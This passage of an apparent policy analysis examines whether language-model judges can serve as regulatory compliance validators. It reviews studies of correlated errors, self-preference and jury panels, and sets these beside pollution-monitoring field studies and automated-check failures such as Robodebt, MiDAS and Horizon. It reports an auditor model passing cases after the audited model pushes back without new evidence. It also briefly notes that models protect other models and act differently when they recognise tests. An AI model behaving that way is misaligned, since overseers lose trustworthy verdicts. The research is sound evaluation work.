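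A judge can produce this pattern without favouring any model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that if a judge would give a wrong answer itself, it will mark that answer as correct when another model gives it. In their data, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. So a mistaken validator could raise false alarms about a product that is right.

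Kim and colleagues use a simpler measure of overlap, which is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed.

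Random choice is a lenient baseline because exam writers try to make some wrong options tempting, and strangers would also fall for the same ones. Kim and colleagues' test with résumés is closer to a compliance judgement. They had 20 models rate how well applicants fitted jobs, and compared the ratings with human ones for 450 résumé-job pairs. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from human error, because one odd human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

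Both teams found that the errors of more accurate models overlap more. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. CAPA rose with accuracy, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of the rise. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in all three datasets, even after allowing for shared developers. If the trend continues, a regulator that upgrades its validator will miss fewer violations in total, but the company's own model will also miss a growing share of those. Neither team has established why this happens, and results from exam questions may not carry over to legal files.

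### Whether judges favour their own text

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether language models favour their own writing when they judge résumés. They used 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were widely used. For each résumé, they had several models each write a new opening summary from the rest of the text, and left everything else unchanged. Each model then saw its own summary and the person's in random order and picked the stronger one.

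After controlling for quality, the five larger models had a self-preference of 67 to 82 percentage points, which is the gap between how often a model picks its own summary and how often it picks an equally good human one. GPT-4o, at 82 points, would pick its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one 9% of the time. Two smaller models had gaps of 28 and 12 points, and the smallest had none.

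Xu and colleagues controlled for quality in two ways. They first used a regression that allowed for length, vocabulary, tone, grammar and how closely the summary matched the rest of the résumé. They also asked 18 people to choose the better summary without knowing who had written it. The three models tested this way consistently chose their own summaries even when these people preferred the human one. This second check is small, since each person judged only 30 pairs, but it addresses the objection that the models chose their own summaries because they were better written.

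The 67% to 82% figure applies only to comparisons with human writing. Dussert cites it as a bias towards a model's own family, a different claim with much weaker support. When Xu and colleagues had models choose between their own summary and another model's, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own by 12% to 15.5% after statistical controls, while GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's. None of the differences between models was statistically significant when human judgements were the benchmark. GPT-4o may therefore favour text written by language models in general, but the experiment did not test this by having it compare another model's summary with the human one.

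Xu and colleagues simulated résumé shortlisting by language models in 24 occupations. Résumé versions written by the evaluating model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than versions written by humans. A small company that writes its own compliance documentation could be at a similar disadvantage if a language model judged that documentation, although nobody seems to have tested this.

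Much of the earlier evidence for self-preference has a flaw. Researchers often measured how frequently a model prefers its own wrong answer to another model's right one, but a model that got a question wrong probably doesn't understand it well enough to judge anyone's answer. To control for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with a different model's wrong answer to the same question and measured whether the judge still voted for it.

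On one general-knowledge exam, Llama-3.3-70B gave its own wrong answers 65% of its vote on average. It gave other models' wrong answers about 42%, so only the 23-point difference can be self-preference. For a smaller Llama model, the difference was close to zero. Roytburg and colleagues reran the experiments of four earlier papers with this control, which accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference on average. About half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. Larger Qwen models still favoured themselves, even on some tasks with objectively right answers. The résumé study was not among the four papers, so its figures have not been checked with this kind of control.

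*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges favour text by other models in their own family, using four families of openly available models and 9,312 comparisons. It measured how much more support a family's answers got from that family's judge than from the other three judges. All four families favoured their own, by 3.4 to 8.4 points, and adding human judgements of quality to the analysis didn't shrink the effect. Qwen and Yi, a weaker family, had the same bias, 7.6 points. Checking only whether each judge prefers its own family's answers would give Qwen a bias of 16 points and Yi none, mainly because Qwen's answers were better.

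Familiarity may explain much of the bias. Text from a judge's own model family was about twice as predictable to it per word, and controlling for this reduced the estimated bias by 61%. This is a statistical association, so it doesn't prove that predictability causes the bias.

A bias of seven points could decide a close case, but inconsistency was a worse problem for these judges. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, the judge picked a different winner in 55% of the pairs. For the Gemma judge, it was 79%. A regulator who worries about a validator judging models from its own family should first check whether the validator gives the same verdict when it sees the same case twice.

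### Panels from different model families

Using several judges from different companies might cancel out the quirks of any one judge. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the AI company Cohere, proposed this approach. Across six datasets, panels of smaller models from different families did better than a single large judge and showed less bias towards their own models, at less than a seventh of the cost.

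Later tests suggest that such panels contain far fewer independent opinions than they have members. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families do tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For three of the four tasks, the right answer was the majority view of 100 people. With k judges and an average correlation r between their errors, the number of effective votes is

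k / [1 + (k − 1)r].

On the first task, the average correlation between judges (r) was 0.39, so nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise that number above 1/r, or about 2.6.

| Task | Best single judge | Panel of nine | Panel if errors were independent | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% | 2.2 |
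| The same, with other sentences (SNLI) | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% | 2.4 |
| Which explanation is more plausible? (AlphaNLI) | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 2.5 |
| Which AI answer is better? (RewardBench) | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% | 2.0 |

The panel beat its best member only once, by 0.2 points. Kohli says this doesn't contradict Verga and colleagues, because a panel can beat a typical judge and still lose to the best one. To identify the best judge, a regulator needs a good set of planted files with known answers. Without one, it would be safer using a panel.

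By the formula for joint misses, if two monitors each miss 10% of violations and their errors have a correlation of 0.39, the second catches about 55% of what the first misses. It would catch 90% if their errors were independent. In Kohli's test, the correlation averaged about 0.44 for models from the same family and 0.39 for models from different families, so buying from different companies lowers it only slightly. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google. Having the judges reason step by step before answering made their errors more alike.

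Ambiguity in Kohli's questions probably explains some of the judges' shared errors, since an answer counted as an error may be a reasonable minority view. But even on the questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges provided only 2.7 effective votes.

Larger panels don't help much either. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that a panel of 32 models had about two effective votes on the three tasks that use human majorities. The panel's votes also reproduced the spread of human opinion about as well as two to four people picked at random. That spread matters for standards on which lawyers disagree.

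Li and colleagues also found that some panels are better than others of the same size. They began with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them with weaker but less similar models. In all eight cases they tried, the panel became more diverse and 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate. The models they removed were among the six best individually, but their verdicts mostly duplicated those of the other judges. Choosing the replacements required known answers, which planted files could also provide.

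Xu and colleagues tried to reduce self-preference by adding two very small models to each large one and taking a majority vote. GPT-4o's bias against human summaries fell from 82% to 30%. The small models reduced the bias somewhat more than random votes would have. If two of three votes are random, the majority follows the large model 75% of the time, which halves any bias, in this case to 41%. Random votes would also halve the large model's ability to tell good summaries from bad ones, and Xu and colleagues don't report whether their panel still chose good summaries. Telling the large models to ignore who wrote the text reduced the bias from 79% to 30% for Llama but only from 72% to 60% for DeepSeek.

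*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a bias that language-model judges share, so a vote among them cannot remove it. Their ratings of other models' behaviour matched how those models described themselves in a questionnaire, while human ratings of the same samples did not. A regulator who treated a model's self-description and the verdict of a panel of such judges as independent evidence would be overconfident.

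### Sending disagreements to a person

Panels of AI judges usually settle disagreements by a vote. Dussert proposes treating disagreement as a warning instead. GovLLM is designed to pass a case to a person only when the judges' scores differ by more than a set amount, which it treats as a sign that the rule is uncertain for that case. Dussert leaves testing this idea to future work.

Kohli's results suggest that disagreement among judges is a warning sign of error. On the first task, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 questions and were right on 91% of those. On the other 681, the majority was right only 63% of the time. A person who reviewed all 681 would see 251 of the panel's 280 errors, compared with about 191 in a random sample of the same size, but would have to read two thirds of the cases. A regulator might have fewer to read, since Kohli deliberately included many questions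 on which people disagree.

She would miss the other 29 errors, because all nine judges made the same mistake. If the judges had been independent, about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong, instead of 9%. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies committees that accept a piece of database code only when every judge approves it. A validator that required unanimity before passing a product would also miss mistakes that all its judges shared.

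The regulator can fix this by back-checking some unanimous verdicts as well. With an error rate of 9%, a random sample of about 32 unanimous verdicts would have a 95% chance of containing at least one error, and a regulator that found one would know not to rely on unanimity.

Dussert also interprets disagreement between judges as a sign that the law is unclear. Kohli's data support this only weakly, because the correlation between the judges' disagreement and people's disagreement was 0.30. Judges that change their answer when someone reorders the text will often disagree for reasons unrelated to the law, so a competent lawyer would probably find many of the cases sent to a person easy.

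### What happens after a monitor raises a problem

All of these tests end with the judge's verdict, but in practice a company that receives an unfavourable verdict will usually reply. Rohit Krishnan simulated this in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2026), an essay on his blog, Strange Loop Canon. He set up 150 cases about purchasing, exceptions to access rules, and the disclosure of an AI model's weaknesses. One AI system, the actor, defended a decision with some evidence, but not enough to satisfy the policy. A second, the auditor, gave a first verdict in private. In most cases the actor then replied, and the auditor gave its final verdict.

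In the 25 cases without a reply from the actor, the auditor never passed a decision that it should have rejected. When the actor replied, the auditor changed an unfavourable verdict to a pass, sometimes with caveats, in about 12% of cases, although the actor had offered no new evidence. In one example, a model had met its overall target but did badly for a group of small-business customers. The auditor identified this gap, and the actor admitted it but suggested certifying the model anyway, with a disclosure and follow-up tests. The auditor agreed in one in eight such cases. When Krishnan reminded the auditor to stay independent and rely on evidence, the share of cases changed to a pass fell from 12% to 4%.

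The experiment is informal, and the numbers are small. If the true rate of false passes were 12% with or without a reply, 25 cases in a row without one would still occur about 4% of the time. Krishnan doesn't name the models or say how many cases the reported rates of 12% and 4% are based on, so nobody can calculate how uncertain those rates are or repeat the experiment exactly. The scoring is also debatable. The policy in the example excused weaknesses that the company had disclosed, so a pass on condition of disclosure is arguably sensible. All the failures that remained after the reminder were in cases of this kind.

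The experiment supports the claim that a monitor can notice a problem without counting it in its final verdict, though it doesn't show that 12% of real audits would go wrong. GPT-5.5's lower score after a user's unfounded objection, in the test by Virgolin and colleagues, also supports this claim. Most tests of validators record only the first verdict, and they could easily add a round of replies.

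Krishnan suggests a rule for such replies. An auditor that has found a required condition unproven may change its verdict only if the company supplies evidence for that condition or the auditor explains why the condition isn't required after all. He concedes that this is strict, because a company may have a good argument that relies on facts already in the file. A regulator could allow such arguments but have a person review every verdict that changes from a violation to a pass without new evidence. Such changes should be far rarer than ordinary disagreements between judges.

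Researchers have reported that some models act to protect other models, and that some behave differently when they appear to recognise a test. A monitor's score on a certification test may therefore overstate how well it performs in use, even if its developer was honest. Certification can still screen out bad monitors, but the certificate should depend on ongoing rechecks of verdicts the monitor has given in its everyday work.

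## Field studies of automatic monitors and paid auditors

Pollution regulators had reasons to recheck routine verdicts long before anyone proposed doing so for AI, and economists have measured the effects. They have also studied what happens when sensors replace readings reported by officials, and when polluters know in advance which days a sensor will be off. None of these studies involves a language model, but they show what real firms, officials and drivers did after monitoring changed, which tests using exam questions and invented documents can't show.

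### Auditors whom the polluter does not pay

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must have an outside auditor measure their wastewater and smoke in three seasons each year. The auditor reports the results to the state's pollution regulator, but the factory chooses and pays the auditor. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost around 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the area. Some auditors were probably reporting readings they had never taken.

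Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. A lottery placed about half of them in the new system for two years, with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
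- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also took measurements at some of the plants in the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of plants there met the limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Suspiciously, 73% of the auditors' figures fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the engineers'.

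Across all pollutants, false passes made up about 29% of readings in the old system and 5% in the new one. As a share of the readings that broke a limit, they fell from about 65% to about 14%. These figures come from the difference between the auditors' and the engineers' pass rates, so they exclude errors that cancel out. Some auditing firms worked in both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules, so the new system did not simply attract better auditors.

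About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower among plants in the new system than among those in the old one. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues think those readings are genuine.

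But the share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, probably because the regulator seldom punished other plants severely. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, and in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it more than tenfold. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a serious penalty was likely. A more accurate validator would presumably also achieve little if nobody acted on its findings.

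The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that they depend on each other. An auditor who gets a higher fee but no back-checks can take the money and still file false reports, and one who faces back-checks but relies on the plant for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. There is some separate evidence for the accuracy bonus, since reported pollution in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations just when the bonus began, but the researchers did not randomise that timing. The experiment also can't show how large a penalty is needed for back-checks to work in practice. In the first year there was no stated penalty, and auditors could only guess that they might lose future work if they filed false reports.

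A regulator could copy the package for validators by assigning their operators at random, paying them from a levy on the industry and rechecking a sample of verdicts. An operator who depends on the hiring company for its next contract has the same motive as a Gujarati auditor, whether it uses a gas sensor or a language model. The rechecks would be harder to copy because lawyers who read the same file may not agree, whereas engineers who sample the same pipe with the same method should get similar numbers.

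About 30% of the plants in each group filed no audit report, and back-checks could not fill this gap. Duflo and colleagues suspect that especially dirty plants were among the non-filers under the old system. A validator has the same limit, because it can check only the files it receives.

### Taking the readings away from officials

Another approach is to remove the person who might lie, as China did with its urban air monitors. The central government had relied on reports from lower-level officials. *Automating air pollution monitoring* (American Economic Association, 2022) describes how an automatic monitoring programme introduced in 2014 revealed how much those officials had underreported pollution.

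Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used the different days on which cities automated their monitoring to measure underreporting of pollution. Actual pollution should not jump on the day a city switches to automatic monitoring, so a sudden jump in the reported figures must come from the reporting. In 654 comparisons of figures before and after a switch, known as regression discontinuity designs, reported levels of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. If the automatic readings were right, the earlier reports had been about 26% too low.

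The false figures probably harmed people who relied on them. After automation, residents searched online more often for face masks and air filters, which suggests they had protected themselves too little before.

In the 2020 working-paper version, Greenstone and colleagues also found more underreporting in poorer cities and in cities with dirtier air, as one would expect if officials were hiding bad news. But the jump on the day of the switch could also include honest errors in the old measurements, so some of the 35% may not have been deliberate.

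This study gives the strongest support for automation of all the field studies, but it covers only the first step of enforcement, gathering evidence. The new monitors reported a concentration and were not used to judge whether a city had done everything reasonable to reduce it. The result is therefore a good argument for collecting logs and test results automatically, but a much weaker one for letting a language model judge them.

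### Sensors on the polluter's premises

Automatic readings are less convincing when the monitored firm maintains the sensor. China also requires many large polluters to run sensors in their chimneys and publish the readings every hour. In July 2014, the sulphur dioxide limit for existing coal power plants fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most places, and to 50 in the most polluted and populous regions.

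*Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared the chimney readings with measurements from a NASA satellite. The satellite can't separate one plant's emissions from its neighbours', so the study used 35 plants that each made up at least half of the coal power capacity within 35 kilometres.

| New limit | Change in the plants' own readings | Change in the satellite readings |
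|---|---|---|
| 200 mg/m³ | −28% | −19% |
| 50 mg/m³ | −40% | about 0% |

Karplus and colleagues report these changes in logarithmic units, which the table converts to ordinary percentages. Their figure of 51% for the chimney readings in the strictest regions is equivalent to a fall of about 40%.

Where the limit was 200, the satellite data broadly matched the plants' readings. The falls in the two sets of readings were almost identical when Karplus and colleagues included only plants with at least 70% of the local capacity. Where the limit was 50, the plants reported a much larger improvement, but the satellite detected none.

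Falsification is one possible explanation. Plants in the strictest regions had the most to gain from it, and the penalties for falsifying data had historically been lower than those for breaking the limit. It is also suspicious that reported compliance in these regions improved substantially after gaps in the data, but hardly changed after gaps elsewhere. The gaps lasted 19 days on average, and firms attributed them to faulty pollution controls.

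But the plants could also have moved production to dirtier boilers that had no sensor, and every published reading might still have been accurate. Karplus and colleagues looked for increased pollution from other factories nearby and found no sign of it.

The comparison in the strictest regions is also small, with 190 monthly observations, probably from seven or eight plants, and wide margins of error. The discrepancy justifies an inspection, but it doesn't prove fraud. Cheating was not universal, since nearly half of the plants in those regions were still reporting levels above the new limit in June 2016.

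Attestation would help rule out only one of these explanations. It could show that nobody had altered a reading after the sensor produced it, but not that the sensor covered every boiler. The hiring company could exploit the same weakness by sending some applications through an older, unmonitored version of its program.

### Days when nobody is measuring

An accurate sensor can still give misleading results if people know when it is on. In the United States, many stations that measure particles in the air operate only every sixth day, because someone has to collect the filters and send them to a laboratory. A station on this schedule costs about $21,000 a year, compared with $41,000 for daily monitoring. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the calendar before the year begins.

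Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to measure pollution on the five days between readings. From 2001 to 2013, particle pollution near 1,193 of these stations was 1.6% higher on days without monitoring, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap exceeded 7% when the county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual limit.

Weather doesn't follow a six-day calendar, so it can't easily explain the gap. Zou also found no gap around stations that measured every day, or around more than 800 stations that monitored pollutants with no legal limit. When a six-day station closed, the gap around it disappeared because the air became dirtier on the former monitoring days and hardly changed on the others. Polluters therefore seem to have cut emissions on monitoring days, much as Volkswagen's cars did during emissions tests, without polluting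 more on the other days to compensate.

It is less clear who was responsible. The law penalises counties with dirty air, which gives both local governments and factories a motive. Zou found that on monitoring days, local authorities were 10% more likely to issue a public warning asking people to drive less and save energy. This affected only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so it can explain little of the gap by itself, but it suggests that some officials took the monitoring schedule into account. Large gaps were also more common in counties where many people worked in wood-product manufacturing. Those factories often have spare capacity and can postpone work for a day, which coal power plants can't easily do.

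The EPA's own Inspector General has since found worse air during offline periods at nearly 36% of intermittent stations and suggested that polluters may be timing their emissions, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Watchdog Finds Oversight in Agency Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025). This supports Zou's concern, but how strongly depends on how much worse the air had to be for a station to be counted. By chance alone, the air would look at least slightly worse on offline days at about half of all stations.

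A local authority can also switch a monitor off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether American air monitors stopped working more often when local governments expected bad air. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with pollution alerts. They studied more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

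More frequent monitoring appears to help. Around stations that operated every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and could have been zero. Zou is less confident about random schedules, because field crews need notice and the local governments that receive the schedule might pass it on. A software monitoring agent needs no filters or field crew, so it can run continuously or at random times for little extra money.

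The Acid Rain Program, an American trading scheme for power plant emissions, has a neat way of handling missing data. In an interview with Resources, an environmental policy magazine, Zou explains that if a plant's data are too incomplete, the EPA fills the gaps with the highest recent reading. A plant that switches off its sensor to hide one day of high emissions may then have to account for several such days. He says that plants in the scheme supply very complete data. A regulator could similarly treat missing hours in an AI agent's execution trace as violations, although this would sometimes penalize firms for genuine technical faults.

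### When drivers obey one rule and break another

Even continuous, accurate monitoring can fail if it covers only part of what matters. American truck drivers must rest after working a set number of hours. Since April 2018, federal regulators have enforced a rule requiring trucks to carry electronic logging devices, which record driving time automatically and are much harder to falsify than paper logbooks. The Department of Transportation had estimated that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

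Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, used data from four million roadside inspections to study how truck drivers responded to federally mandated monitoring devices. According to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*, drivers complied with the limits on hours far more often, but many also began to speed and drive more aggressively, and crashes may have increased overall. Criminologists call this shift from one offence to another offence displacement. Drivers earn more by covering more miles, so when the devices stopped them from driving longer, they had a reason to drive faster.

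The evidence is stronger for speeding than for crashes. Inspectors record speeding directly, while the number of crashes also depends on traffic, weather and other factors. FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* reports that the US government can't confirm that the devices have made roads safer. That is disappointing given the rule's precise forecast, but it doesn't show that the devices made roads more dangerous.

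The devices measured driving time, and drivers obeyed the rule about it. An AI monitor could succeed in the same limited way. Suppose a regulator requires the hiring company's staff to review 400 of the program's rankings a day, and a monitor counts the reviews. The count will probably reach 400. But if the company hires nobody new, each review will be shorter, and the staff may notice fewer unfair rankings than before. To find out, the regulator would have to measure something other than the count, such as how many planted errors the reviewers catch.

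### Where a second measurement comes from

Researchers found all these problems because they had a source of information that the people under scrutiny did not control. In Gujarat they had the engineers' visits, and in the studies by Karplus and Zou they had a satellite. Clustering just below the limit was a warning sign in Gujarat, but it could have had an innocent explanation, such as plants doing exactly as much cleaning as the law required. Only the engineers' measurements ruled that out. Validator scores could similarly cluster just above the pass mark because firms resubmit files until they pass, or because they stop improving them once they do.

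Satellites are cheap for regulators but can't check most individual plants. Only 16% of the Chinese plants were isolated enough for the comparison, and the satellite in Zou's study passed once a day, at around 10:30 a.m. Satellite data are better for deciding where to send inspectors than for imposing fines. Visits cost more but can identify a particular false report. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the whole Gujarat reform, including new pollution equipment, at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at about $7,300.

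For the hiring program, the nearest equivalent to a visit would be for the regulator to submit pairs of invented applications through the company's public website, with the two applications in each pair differing only in the applicant's sex. If the company couldn't recognise the invented applicants, it couldn't tidy up this evidence in advance. Asking a second language model to read the company's documentation would be much cheaper, but it would add no independent evidence, just as a second official would add none by copying down the reading from the same chimney sensor.

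## Cases in which an automated check failed and how that came to light

The studies in Gujarat and China found false readings because researchers went looking for them. In other cases, people harmed by a faulty automated check complained for years before anyone in authority accepted they were right. Four well-documented failures involve an Australian welfare scheme, an American unemployment agency, the British Post Office and Volkswagen.

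| | Robodebt (Australia) | MiDAS (Michigan) | Horizon (UK) | Volkswagen (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule applied | Benefits depend on income in each fortnight | Claimants must report their wages for each week | A branch's cash must match its transactions | Exhaust must stay under a limit |
| What was wrong | Yearly income spread evenly over fortnights | Quarterly wages spread evenly over weeks; missing data | Software faults that made money seem to be missing | Cars that cleaned their exhaust only during the test |
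| Who should have caught it | Government lawyers, a tribunal, the Ombudsman | The agency's staff, federal officials | The Post Office, its supplier Fujitsu, the courts | Federal and Californian regulators |
| What exposed it | Test cases in court | Claimants' lawyers, a congressman, a state review | A campaign and a civil lawsuit | Road measurements by a university |
| Time from first use to official confirmation | Over 4 years | About 3 years | About 20 years | About 7 years |

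### How averaging created debts in Australia

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but tax records often show only what an employer paid her over a year. From July 2015, the government used the yearly figures to look for people it had overpaid, in a scheme later known as Robodebt. A program compared the tax record with the income a person had reported while on benefits. If the two differed and she didn't supply payslips to explain why, the department could divide the tax figure by the number of fortnights it covered, treat the average as her income in each one, and calculate a debt.

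Suppose a student finishes her course in December and starts a full-time job in January. The Australian tax year runs from July to June, so she studies for about 13 fortnights of it and works for 13. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, she can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any of it, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. She earns nothing while studying, then earns A$2,000 a fortnight in her job and stops claiming. She earns A$26,000 over the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

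| | Income per fortnight of study | Benefit due | Benefit paid | Overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | A$0 | A$500 | A$500 | A$0 |
| After averaging | A$1,000 | A$50 | A$500 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, averaging produces a debt of A$5,850, although she reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. If someone on the same benefit all year earned A$2,600 in a single fortnight and didn't report it, she owes A$500. Spread over 26 fortnights, her earnings come to A$100 each, too little to reduce her benefit, so the calculation finds no debt.

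Income averaging is only safe for people with steady earnings. This rules out many people who don't work standard full-time hours, particularly students, as Peter Whiteford explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Whiteford wrote an expert report for the royal commission that later investigated the scheme.

The fault was easy to understand, and some of the people responsible for checking the department understood it. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, a tribunal rejected averaging in numerous cases and oversight agencies held several inquiries, yet the scheme continued until 2019. The tribunal's decisions applied only to the people who had appealed. The department didn't challenge those decisions, so no higher body made a ruling that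 would have covered everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) devoted a section of its report to the lawyers, the tribunal, the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner as checks that "did not or could not" stop the scheme.

Test cases in the Federal Court finally led the Australian government to concede, in November 2019, that a debt calculated by averaging income under its robodebt scheme was invalid. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that by then the government had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking and insurance regulator, APRA, notes the commission's finding that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the Social Security Act's rules on calculating income.

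The government agreed in 2020 to repay A$751 million and add A$112 million in interest, according to a timeline in The Conversation. After the royal commission's report, the claimants' lawyers appealed against that settlement, and the Federal Court approved a new one in June 2026. The new settlement provides A$475 million in additional compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. People who want an individual assessment can expect payments to begin in mid-2028, about 13 years after the scheme started.

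### Automated fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency made almost the same mistake, but it accused people of fraud as well as asking for money back. Between October 2013 and August 2015, its MiDAS system issued many fraud findings without any human review. Claimants reported their wages week by week, but the agency often had an employer's total for the quarter, which it spread evenly across the weeks. A woman who worked for six weeks, lost her job and then claimed benefits would therefore seem to have concealed wages she earned while on benefits.

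Some findings had other causes. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records suggesting that a data-import fault often left the $47 million system without all the information it needed. Northern Express reports on a woman whose part-time employer paid her every two weeks. She reported half of each payment for each week, but the employer reported what she had actually earned each week, and MiDAS recorded the difference as fraud. She needed a year and a half to clear her name and learned the details of the accusation only near the end.

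The state later reviewed its fraud findings in stages. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the counts for the first group, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives interim figures for the second. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) gives the total.

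| Fraud findings | Reviewed | Reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the computer alone | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| By the computer with some staff involvement, up to May 2017 | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |
| Total at the end of the review, August 2017 | over 62,000 | about 44,000 | about 70% |

The well-known 93% figure is the share of fraud findings that the state reversed, not the share of honest claimants that MiDAS accused. MiDAS may never have flagged most honest claimants, and when fraud is rare, even a modest false-alarm rate makes most flags wrong. A reversal also doesn't prove that the claimant was honest. Averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals in the second group, and the agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, which employers often failed to do. Some of these claimants may have committed fraud that the agency couldn't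 prove, but it shouldn't have penalized them without proof.

The accused had little chance to correct these mistakes. A state audit found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give proper notice, so people couldn't appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The state also benefited from the penalties. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the fund for penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that the legislature had just taken $10 million from it to help balance the budget. This income gave Michigan a motive to overlook false alarms, much as a certifier paid by the company that hires it has a motive to overlook false passes.

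Much of the pressure for a review came from outside the agency. BridgeDetroit credits Steve Gray, an advocate for claimants who later ran the agency, with exposing the flaws. Michigan congressman Sander Levin pressed the state to re-examine its cases, and the federal Department of Labor disallowed the averaging. The agency said it had stopped issuing automatic findings in August 2015, but in May 2016 Michigan Public reported that many people involved doubted whether a person really reviewed each flag.

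The litigation took longer than the review. Bridge Michigan reports that the state agreed to sweeping reforms in 2017. In 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. The state then settled a class action for $20 million.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office, recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash the branch should hold. Faults in the software sometimes made money appear to be missing when it wasn't. The Post Office demanded that subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran the branches, make up these shortfalls. It also brought its own prosecutions, charging many subpostmasters with theft or false accounting.

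Horizon only reported a discrepancy, but a rule of evidence helped prosecutors treat it as proof. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sets out the rule's history. Under section 69 of a 1984 act, anyone relying on a computer-produced document had to show that the computer had been working properly or that any fault had not affected the document. Parliament repealed the section on the recommendation of the Law Commission, the official body that advises on law reform. Since 2000, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If the defendant can show that the software may have malfunctioned, the prosecution has to prove that it did not.

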